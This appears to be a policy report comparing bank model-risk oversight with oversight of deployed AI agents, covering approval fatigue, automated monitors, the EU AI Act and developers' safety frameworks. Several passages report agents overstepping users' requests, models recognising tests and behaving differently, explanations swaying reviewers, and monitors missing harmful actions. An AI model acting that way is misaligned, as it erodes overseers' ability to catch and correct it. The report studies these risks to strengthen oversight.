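Judging each bank separately seems better than excusing all of them, at least after the first weeks. Britain switched to this approach when it ended its general relief on 30 September 2020. The PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) required banks to apply if they wanted to exclude back-testing exceptions that did not result from defects in their models. The underlying European law, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the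 back-testing addend* (2020), covered only exceptions from January 2020 to December 2021.

The European Union has since set out when such relief may apply, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/789* (2025). The European Banking Authority must first find severe cross-border stress, or a major shift in markets, that makes the test results a poor guide to model quality. It has to consider how quickly the stress appeared and how volatility compares with levels during the financial crisis and the pandemic. A jump in volatility alone may not be enough. Someone still has to make the judgment, but under conditions that legislators set in advance.

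### What people still have to decide

Direct comparisons of automatic and discretionary controls are scarce. The Basel backtest applied to every bank that used these models for capital, so there is no similar group of banks without it to compare them with. The backtest has outlasted the FHFA modelling office's voluntary backtests, but an agency office and a large trading bank differ in too many ways for this to show much about which kind of control lasts longer. The case for automatic controls rests mostly on their design and on how banks behave near the thresholds.

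An automatic rule still depends on people choosing what to measure, and a poor choice can weaken it for years. The backtest counts a loss slightly above the forecast the same as one ten times larger. In 1996 the Committee told supervisors to worry more about large excesses, but the size of an excess does not affect the multiplier. A capital penalty based on yearly defaults would often come years late for the small-firm model, so an expiry date is a better trigger.

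People also have to notice when a bank is gaming the measure. A record with no exceptions should raise suspicion, since an accurate model has only about a 0.7% chance of going 500 trading days without one, but the Basel multipliers treat zero exceptions the same as four. Supervisors could require a review after two years without an exception. This would rarely affect a bank with an accurate model, and it would have caught the inflated Canadian forecasts.

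Finally, whoever decides on exceptions to the rule should not gain from granting them. Exceptions should also expire. If Credit Suisse's 2017 waiver of the margin surcharge on Archegos had expired after three months, the surcharge would have returned unless somebody had made the case for another waiver.

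## How people oversee deployed AI now and how it differs from a credit model

Suppose the small-firm lender from the earlier examples starts using an AI agent alongside its credit model. An agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act, observe the result and choose its next step. This one reads an applicant's accounts, emails the applicant for missing documents and drafts the memo that the loan officer reads before deciding. The credit model gives one number per applicant, while the agent might take 40 actions on the same application, any of which could go wrong.

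### Four ways to oversee an agent

The bank could require a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. This can prevent harm, but somebody has to answer 40 requests per application. Or a person could watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. That takes fewer decisions, but the person has to notice the problem before the agent does something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

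Staff could also review finished work by reading a sample of memos or the log of what the agent did. This is closest to how banks monitor credit models, and it is better at finding a repeated fault than at preventing a single one. Finally, the bank could have software check every action and report suspicious ones. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems before release, explains that such monitoring can trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a human reviewer.

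People who work with agents mix these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that practitioners set limits in advance, watch the work and check it afterwards. How much they check depends on trust, the task's importance, the consequences of an action and time pressure. Time pressure is the worrying factor, because a reviewer's hurry doesn't make an action any safer.

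*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers look at results in aggregate and redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. Banks divide the work similarly among loan officers, validators and compliance staff. The paper's test of oversight is whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Most research on agents measures something easier, such as how often people approve an agent's actions or interrupt it.

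Many institutions may not have built formal oversight of AI yet. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) covers 75 large American money managers that disclose using AI in their regulatory filings, and only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. A firm can have a policy without mentioning it in a filing, so the true number may be higher. But where a firm has no policy, the control was never established, so its absence is not a lapse.

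### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of figures on how oversight changes with experience. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it changes a file or runs a command, but the user can switch to full auto-approval to let it proceed without asking.

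Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions chose it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and the point where the agent stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse an action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. If that is right, oversight may have improved, because users who aren't constantly answering requests can pay attention to the work as a whole.

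People may instead have switched the requests off because they got tired of them, and the extra interruptions may not replace what they gave up. Anthropic's breakdown of why users interrupt gives this some support. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. People mostly seem to interrupt to steer the work, so interruptions could nearly double without anyone stopping more harmful actions.

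There are also more ordinary explanations. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes every new user towards approval. The comparison may also involve different kinds of people, because the heaviest users may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

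Some evidence from Anthropic's employees suggests that less intervention can be justified. Between August and December 2025, employees went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But an agent can complete its task and still delete something it should not have, so a higher success rate does not establish that employees caught the harmful actions.

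Deciding between the two readings requires knowing what share of harmful actions new and experienced users each stop, which Anthropic's published figures on approvals and interruptions do not measure. A researcher could plant unwanted actions in the sessions of consenting users and record how many each group stopped and whether they did so before any damage. The tasks would have to be equally hard, and the researcher would have to follow the same people as they gained experience. If experienced users who watch stop at least as large a share as new users who approve, Anthropic's reading is right.

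Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the study's findings, since it sells the agent and uses the study to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. That argument could still be correct. The bigger limitation for long-term oversight is that the study covers only late 2025 and early 2026, and no user in the comparison had been a customer for more than about five months.

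### What researchers have measured about approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure does not prove fatigue, because a perfectly careful user would accept 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. The relevant measure is the share of harmful requests that users accept.

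Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports an experiment in which 113 people with no professional software background each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or rejected every action individually allowed about 40% of these seven.

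Fatigue can hardly explain this result, because there were only 18 requests and more than a third of them were bad. More likely, participants did not recognise that the agent was overstepping, or did not mind. Real users face far more requests, and a much smaller share of them are bad. Laboratory research on rare targets suggests that people miss more of the bad requests when they are rare.

Another group in the experiment first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rule could be to allow it, forbid it or ask each time. About 60% of the unwanted actions still went ahead, even though people could think about the risk calmly in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran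 under rules that allowed them. In a third group, where a model reviewed the actions, about 46% of the unwanted ones went ahead.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 real-world reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request left out information the user needed, such as which files a command would change. (Some reports fell into both groups.) The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm. It does suggest that better attention alone would not have been enough, since even an alert person cannot judge a request without knowing its effect.

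### Following the same reviewers for seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Many reviews only comment, so the approval rate is low even when nobody objects. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

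Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. But the agents may have improved, since their makers updated them during the year, and the study did not measure code quality.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the best explanation, largely because reviewers also wrote less. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, and those whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because reviewers also write fewer comments when there is less to criticise.

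The study's better argument is that approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date. If the agents had improved, new and experienced reviewers should have become more approving at the same time. But a typical reviewer in the sample had done only 17 reviews, and everyone gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog. The study makes a decline in care plausible but doesn't establish it.

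The data cover at most 207 days, which is long for this field. Studies that follow the same reviewers of AI agents for more than a year seem rare or non-existent, partly because few people used such agents before 2025.

Courts have used simpler algorithms for longer, for example to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that Stevenson and Doleac found that automated recommendations influenced judges less over time. The review found no sign that judges rely too much on the systems, though it calls for more long-term studies. So growing deference is not inevitable. But a judge who ignores a recommendation is not necessarily overseeing the system well, because the recommendation may have been right.

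### The argument that oversight wears down skill

A person who approves code without writing any may gradually lose the ability to spot bad code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is happening to people who oversee agents. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over when the machine fails. At the bank, a loan officer who has read only the agent's memos for three years may struggle to find a mistake in a set of accounts.

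Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could feed back into the models. Developers often train models on people's reactions, so if users carelessly approve bad actions, training may make those actions more common.

This argument draws on other people's research and adds no new measurements. Some of that research covers related activities, such as writing essays with a language model, and some consists of developers' accounts of their own experience. The mechanism is believable, and the ambulance study described earlier found that even paramedics who stayed in their jobs lost part of the value of their past experience. But nobody seems to have tested the same overseers of agents year after year to see how quickly they lose the skill, or whether occasional practice would preserve it.

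### How an agent differs from a credit model

Agents differ from credit models in at least six ways that affect oversight, which limits how much of this gap banks' long record with credit models can fill.

| | Credit model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The borrower defaults or repays, typically within a year or a few years | Within minutes for some software, possibly never for advice or plans |
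| Task | One estimate from a fixed list of inputs | Almost anything that people can describe in words |
| Control of updates | Usually the bank | Usually the vendor for the model, and the bank for its instructions and tools |
| Time to replacement | Often years | Often months |
| What one review covers | A formula that produces every score | Mainly the actions reviewed |
| Response to checks | The same inputs give the same score, whoever is checking | The model may recognise a test, and its text can sway a reviewer |

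Software is unusually easy to check because people can run it and errors tend to surface quickly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work, and with long-range planning, where nothing reveals whether a plan was the best one. A loan memo that an agent writes for a bank is closer to legal work, since a borrower may default after an accurate memo or repay even though the agent misread the accounts. Agents that write software can therefore be easier to oversee than a credit model, while those that give advice can be much harder. Most of the data on agents comes from programmers, so it probably makes oversight look easier than it will be in other jobs.

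**Breadth.** Suppose a scorecard has 12 inputs, each sorted into five bands. It scores all of the roughly 244 million possible combinations with the same 48 weights and one constant, which a validator can read in an afternoon. A language model has no comparable list that a person could read, so validators have to test it on examples and hope they resemble what users will ask. A bank can narrow the task by limiting the agent to a few tools and one kind of document, but it then gives up part of the reason for buying a general system.

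A bank decides when to change its own credit model, but a vendor may change a language model that the bank rents. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading strategy depends on another company's language model. An upgrade changes the strategy's returns without triggering an alert, because each part of the system still works. They argue that financial firms' usual controls assume a model behaves consistently between validations. Banks have long had a similar problem with credit models they buy, but one bank may use a vendor's language model for hundreds of different tasks, and the vendor cannot test them all.

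AI companies often release a new model within months of the previous one. A bank can skip releases, but even if it switches only twice a year, it will retire each model before the first year of loan results arrives.

Replacing models quickly reduces some of the problems banks have. A model that is used for six months has little time to become outdated, and its developers are less likely to have left. Frequent replacement also creates a regular occasion for review, and at the FHFA's modelling office the checks that continued were those prompted by a request or a change. But reviewers learn how a model tends to behave by working with it, and some of that knowledge no longer applies after each replacement. A reviewer who has learned that the old agent often misreads lease payments may keep checking leases while the new one makes its mistakes elsewhere.

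A validator who finds a wrong weight in a credit model has found the cause of every score it affected. Reviewing an agent's actions one by one is much less efficient. Suppose a large bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A reviewer who spends a minute on each action and works six hours a day can check 360. If the bank picks them at random, the reviewer will see a harmful one about every three days, and may not recognise it. The bank would need 28 reviewers to approve every action at that pace.

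Anthropic found that on its service for business customers and developers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### When the model can affect its own checks

At JPMorgan in 2012, people had to replace the value-at-risk model to stop its warnings. The model could not change its behavior in response to reviewers. A language model may detect signs in its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested, and behave differently. It also produces explanations of its work, which can persuade a reviewer even when they are wrong.

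*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report that UK AISI published in May 2026, based on 25 expert interviews. The institute divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident, much like a bank's validation, monitoring and findings. It warned that advances in AI could weaken all three.

By December, UK AISI had test results. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. These properties matter because companies now commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works.

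This decline differs from those in the banking record. People may run exactly the same check on each new model and catch less, whereas in a lapse they stop running the check. It resembles drift, except that the check becomes outdated instead of the model. A bank can eventually discover that a test of its credit model has stopped working, because borrowers default whether or not the test predicted they would. If a monitor misses an agent's harmful action and the damage is not obvious, there may be no later event to reveal the miss.

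The institute's results come from pre-release tests, so they do not measure how often monitors fail in ordinary use. They also cover only months. But they undermine the assumption that if a monitoring method works today, it will keep working as long as staff carry it out.

### Where AI is easier to oversee

Agents leave better records than loan officers do. A bank can log every document its agent opens, every email it sends and every change it makes, and an investigator can review them in order a year later. Nobody can review the conversation in which the head of small-firm lending agreed to the 5% limit on young firms. The agent's logs may be split between companies, though. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it cannot reliably connect the separate requests that a business customer's agent sends to its models, or see checks that the customer carries out later.

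Unlike loans, tests can also be repeated. In the earlier example, a bank with 2,000 loans a year needed about two years to notice that the default rate had risen from 2% to 2.5%. Someone with 20,000 test tasks could run them on a new version of an agent within days, with a more than 99% chance of detecting the same rise in its failure rate. This advantage depends on having tasks that a computer can mark, that resemble the real work, and on which the agent behaves as it would in use.

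The biggest advantage is probably cheap automated review. In Anthropic's system, a language model checks Claude Code's riskier actions before they happen. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. To make the reviewing model harder to persuade, Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's actions but hides the agent's explanations.

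If a monitor at the large bank did equally well, it would flag about eight of the ten harmful actions each day, along with 40 harmless ones. One reviewer could then spend seven minutes on each of the 48 flagged actions, and about one in six would be harmful instead of one in a thousand. That would greatly reduce the problem of rare cases, which encouragement doesn't seem to solve when people review every action.

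The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the count leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic advises against using the system in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the model's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

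An automated reviewer is also a learned model, so it needs an owner, a validation date and someone who checks what it misses. If a bank rents both the agent and its reviewer from one vendor, the two may miss the same errors and change on the same day. A bank in the United States would have to set its own checks on the reviewer, because the federal guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

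## What would keep oversight of deployed AI working for years

The failures at banks suggest seven measures for institutions that use AI. None requires new technology, but few institutions seem to have applied them to AI for long.

| Failure in banking | Measure for AI | Tried with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The FHFA's modelling office stopped updating its inventory, and nothing appeared as overdue | An inventory of AI systems in which every entry has an owner and an expiry date | Partly. Some financial firms are building inventories, but expiry dates remain a proposal |
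| Nobody is waiting for a revalidation, so it slips | Approval that lapses unless validators renew it | Only proposed |
| A vendor changes a model, and no alarm goes off | Retesting after every vendor change | Yes, in software teams that rerun their own tests. Less clear elsewhere |
| Reviewers who miss 30% of true cases leave much the same records as those who miss 7% | Planted errors that measure what reviewers miss | In experiments, but apparently not as a routine |
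| Credit Suisse's margin waiver outlasted the reason for it | A written reason and an end date for every waiver | Only proposed |
| Juniors replaced experienced risk staff | A minimum number of skilled reviewers, below which the institution must restrict the system | Only proposed. OpenAI made a related promise about computing power |
| Staff seldom question results that favour them | A check by outsiders | Yes, but mostly before release |

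An AI inventory has to list uses as well as models, because a firm may use one rented language model for hundreds of jobs. *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes a handbook for Singapore's financial sector that covers how to identify AI use and build an inventory. The handbook draws on case studies from financial firms, so some of them have at least started this work.

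It should be easier to make approval expire for an agent than for a credit model. An agent needs passwords or digital keys to read accounts and send email, and IT departments already issue keys that expire. If nobody renews the approval, the agent loses its access. But unless the institution has people ready to take over the work, managers will extend every key on the day it expires.

A firm can retest after a vendor change only if it learns of the change. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm may not know about a risk because its supplier keeps the information confidential. The supplier may not know either, or the risk may arise only when several companies' components work together. The paper proposes regulating suppliers too, while keeping the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, but that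 is a weak reason to doubt this proposal, which would put more duties on companies like Microsoft.

A contract can require the vendor to give notice of new versions, but a firm should also test on a schedule. Reed and colleagues cite research suggesting that an agent's behaviour can shift as its interactions accumulate, which could happen without a new version. Aldridge and Krawciw propose an alarm for this drift in financial agents but have demonstrated it only on synthetic data.

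### A lender with 50,000 hardship requests

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to handle 50,000 hardship requests a year from borrowers who have lost a job or fallen ill and want lower payments for a while. The agent reads payslips and bank statements, then grants or refuses each request. If 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, that is 250 a year. Borrowers who get relief by mistake won't complain, and those refused by mistake may never learn that they qualified.

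If reviewers check *n* requests at random and have a chance *p* of finding an error in each, their chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With *p* at 0.5%, that takes about 600 cases. If reviewers miss 30% of the errors, *p* falls to 0.35% and the number rises to about 855. A lender with 5,000 requests a year needs nearly as many reviews as a large one, so this kind of oversight is relatively expensive for small firms.

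The lender reviews 855 cases every quarter because, with a single yearly sample, a fault that began in January could affect borrowers until December.

| Task | Amount per year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review a random sample | 3,420 requests, 30 minutes each | 1,710 |
| Review planted cases | 200 cases, 30 minutes each | 100 |
| Write planted cases | 200 cases, one hour each | 200 |
| Look for other cases like each error found | 12 errors, 20 hours each | 240 |
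| Retest after vendor changes | 2 changes, 125 hours each | 250 |
| Total | | 2,500 |

The plan is a year's work for two people at 1,250 hours each. Deciding every request by hand at the same pace would take 25,000 hours, or 20 people, so the plan requires about a tenth of the labour that the agent replaces.

The planted cases are invented requests with a wrong decision attached. They go only into the review queue, never into the live system. Each of the two reviewers writes the cases the other will review, so neither knows the answers in advance. At the usual miss rate, the team overlooks about 15 of the 50 planted cases each quarter. The lender treats the quarter's review as failed if the team overlooks 21 or more. At the usual miss rate, this would happen by chance in about 5% of quarters, but it would happen in about 90% if the miss rate had risen to half.

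For each retest, the lender runs the new version of the agent on 5,000 stored requests and reviews only those where the old and new versions disagree. If they disagree on 3%, the lender has 150 cases to review, which takes 75 hours and leaves 50 hours for preparation and a report. This method finds what changed with little review time, but it can't detect an error that both versions make.

The lender also needs to set a stop rule in advance. The agent loses the power to refuse requests if reviewers find eight or more errors in a quarter's sample or don't finish it, or if the review fails on planted cases. The agent may still grant relief and prepare files, because a wrongly granted request costs the lender some money, whereas a borrower who is wrongly refused may lose a home. If the errors are wrongly granted requests, the lender should stop the agent from granting requests too. The agent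 regains the power to refuse only after staff have corrected the cause and a new sample of 855 has passed.

At the normal error rate of 0.5%, reviewers should find about three errors a quarter, and they would reach eight by chance in only about 1% of quarters. If the rate rises to 2%, they should find about 12, and the rule has a 91% chance of stopping the agent in the first quarter. The rule is much less likely to catch small increases quickly. If the rate doubles to 1%, it has about a 25% chance of stopping the agent each quarter and takes a year on average to do so.

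### One reviewer instead of two

In year three, one of the reviewers leaves and the lender does not replace them. Suppose the lender had adopted only the part of the stop rule that counts errors.

| Reviewing team | Cases per quarter | Errors missed | Errors found at the normal rate | Chance of a stop if the rate reaches 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 855 | 30% | 3.0 | 91% |
| One, with half the cases | 428 | 30% | 1.5 | 25% |
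| One, with half the cases and less care | 428 | 50% | 1.1 | 7% |
| One, with all the cases in half the time | 855 | 60% | 1.7 | 38% |

The higher miss rates are guesses, but the second row does not depend on them. Halving the sample cuts the chance of a stop from 91% to 25%, even though the rule is the same. It also lowers the number of errors found, so a manager who sees only that number may conclude that the agent has improved.

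A lender could lower the threshold to five errors, which would bring the chance of a stop with 428 cases back to about 71%. But someone would have to realise that the threshold depends on the sample size, and the person who left may have been the most likely to know that.

The planted cases also stop working, because the remaining reviewer would have to write them and would then recognise them. Unless someone from outside the team takes over writing them, the lender loses its only measure of how much the reviewer misses, just when the reviewer is most likely to miss more.

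The full stop rule works better because it includes unfinished reviews. If a fifth of requests normally end in refusal, staff must decide at least 10,000 requests a year once the agent loses its power to refuse. At half an hour each, this takes 5,000 hours, or four people. Leaving the post empty would save the lender one salary but require four more, so its managers have a strong reason to fill it. They could accept a smaller sample instead, but that would be a deliberate relaxation approved by a named person.

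A reviewer under pressure could still rush through all 855 cases to meet the target. The lender should therefore have someone other than the reviewers write at least some of the planted cases from the start.

### What European law requires after deployment

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the high-risk uses. The hardship agent judges whether borrowers can keep up their payments, so a cautious lender would treat it as high-risk. A lawyer could argue, though, that this differs from credit assessment.

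Three articles of the Act matter most once a system is in use. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it |
| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it appears to present a serious enough risk |
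| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This requirement is close to effective challenge in banking, but it does not mention independence. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but laboratory results on rare cases give little reason to think awareness alone will make them catch more errors.

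None of the three articles sets an interval for retesting or a way to measure what reviewers miss. Only Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers, and only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Wells Fargo's faulty mortgage tool affected borrowers for years, and a lender that deleted its logs after six months could not trace most of the people harmed by such an error. Financial firms must instead keep logs with the records that financial services law requires.

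Article 26 treats a bank as meeting its duty to monitor an AI system if it complies with the governance rules in financial services law. This avoids duplicate work. It also means that AI monitoring at European banks will depend on the same kind of internal controls that the ECB found deficient in its review of credit models.

Most of these duties have not started. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that starting anyway would have raised costs too much. They deliberately postponed a control that had never operated, so the delay is not a lapse.

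The delay does not explicitly cover the monitoring duty in Article 72, so on paper that duty has probably applied since August 2026. But it has little to apply to until the rules that define high-risk systems take effect. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

Older systems leave a more lasting gap. High-risk systems already in use when the rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a lender that starts using a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could stay outside these rules for as long as the model runs. This is a concern because unchanged models are the most likely to drift, and their developers are the most likely to have left, although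 there is a fair argument against imposing new requirements on products that people bought under old ones.

Agents may lose this exemption sooner because vendors often replace the underlying models. That depends largely on whether a replacement counts as a significant change in design, and a provider that wants to avoid new obligations has a reason to call it minor.

The 2026 amendment also strengthened enforcement. The EU's AI Office, which supervises certain systems built by the same developer as their underlying general-purpose model, can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. These continue until the company complies with an order, much as the ECB's limitations on credit models stay in place until somebody acts. The law requires the office to have adequate resources, but the ordinary budget process sets the amount, so the requirement does little to protect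 staffing. The amendment weakened a duty to train staff, however. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI, which the FDIC and two other American agencies left out of their guidelines. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the parts on oversight and risk management take effect a year later, and the parts on controls over a system's life cycle take effect in October 2028. In Britain, according to Reed and colleagues, a review for the Financial Conduct Authority warned that when firms delegate decisions to AI, the regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible.

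### The AI developers' own record

Since 2023, leading AI developers have published their own rules for testing their models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from further training. In October 2024 the company extended the three-month interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly, and disclosed that it had finished one round three days late.

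This relaxation had a date and a believable reason. Lengthening an interval after missing a deadline deserves some suspicion, but the three-day delay was trivial, and Anthropic reported it voluntarily. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests became more thorough.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors carried on. It committed instead to regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances. This change was also deliberate, but Anthropic both granted the exception and benefits from it, a conflict of interest that a bank's independent risk staff are supposed to prevent.

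OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling of effective computing power. The April 2025 version relies more on automated tests, because OpenAI now often improves a model without a large new training run. That reason is sound but limited. The new version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which means another company's behaviour can trigger a waiver.

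The record on staffing is worse. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the computing power it was promised.

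If that report is right, the promised resources were a control that OpenAI never established. The end of the team could be a lapse or a reorganisation, depending on how much of its work continued elsewhere in the company, and OpenAI has not published figures that would show this. One former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated in August 2024 that the number of staff focused on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Some of those who left, including Leike, went on to do similar work at other organisations, so the field kept their knowledge even though OpenAI lost it.

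Outside reviews are more encouraging. In October 2025 the research organisation METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but criticised parts of the argument, which is roughly what a good validator does. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release. But METR cannot order a developer to change anything, and a test before release gives little evidence of how staff will oversee the system three years later.

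If a company has not published a framework, the public cannot see when it relaxes its rules. Developers that publish their rules and changes therefore look worse than they should compared with those that publish little, much as inspected banks do compared with uninspected ones.

### Automated reviewers

The hardship lender could have a second AI system check all 50,000 decisions. Suppose this system catches 60% of the agent's errors and wrongly flags 2% of its correct decisions. It would flag about 1,145 decisions a year, including 150 real errors. If people then review the flagged decisions and miss 30% of the errors, as before, they would find about 105 errors a year, compared with 12 from the random sample.

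| | Random sample only | Automated reviewer and a smaller sample |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases that people review | 0 | 1,145 |
| Random cases that people review | 3,420 | 2,090, all unflagged |
| Hours | 1,710 | about 1,620 |
| Errors found in a year | 12 | about 108 |

Reviewing flagged cases takes about 570 hours. The lender could use most of the time it saves to check a random sample of the decisions that the automated reviewer passed. If it checked 2,090 of these a year, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one error that the automated reviewer missed.

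The smaller sample, of unflagged cases, is essential because it can show that the automated reviewer has become worse. Suppose an update leaves the reviewer catching only 20% of errors. People would then find about 35 errors among the flagged cases instead of 105, and the agent would seem to have improved greatly. Only the sample of unflagged cases would hint at the problem, with about six errors instead of three.

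Automated reviewers are probably the most useful addition to oversight of AI, because they can check everything and their checking does not get worse with repetition. Institutions still need to approve each reviewer for a limited period and retest it whenever it or the model it reviews changes. UK AISI's finding that newer models are becoming harder to monitor is a further reason to keep that period short.

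### Whether fast replacement makes decay irrelevant

If a lender replaces its agent every few months, each version has little time to become outdated, so long-term decay may seem to be a problem only for credit models.

But the lender's review process stays in place while the models change. The review queue, the staff, the waivers and the stop rule may all last ten years, and they can decay as they did at banks. Some errors also persist when the model is replaced. If the agent relies on a calculator that overstates a borrower's costs, as Wells Fargo's tool did, every new version of the agent will use the same wrong figure.

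Fast replacement also leaves less time to check each version. If the vendor changes the model every month, the lender's quarterly sample includes only 285 cases from each version. If errors occur at the normal rate, reviewers then have about a 63% chance of catching at least one per version. Restoring that chance to 95% would take 855 cases a month, or 5,130 hours of review a year instead of 1,710. Retesting 12 versions a year instead of two would add 1,250 hours. The lender would have to triple its reviewing staff or accept a weaker check of each version.

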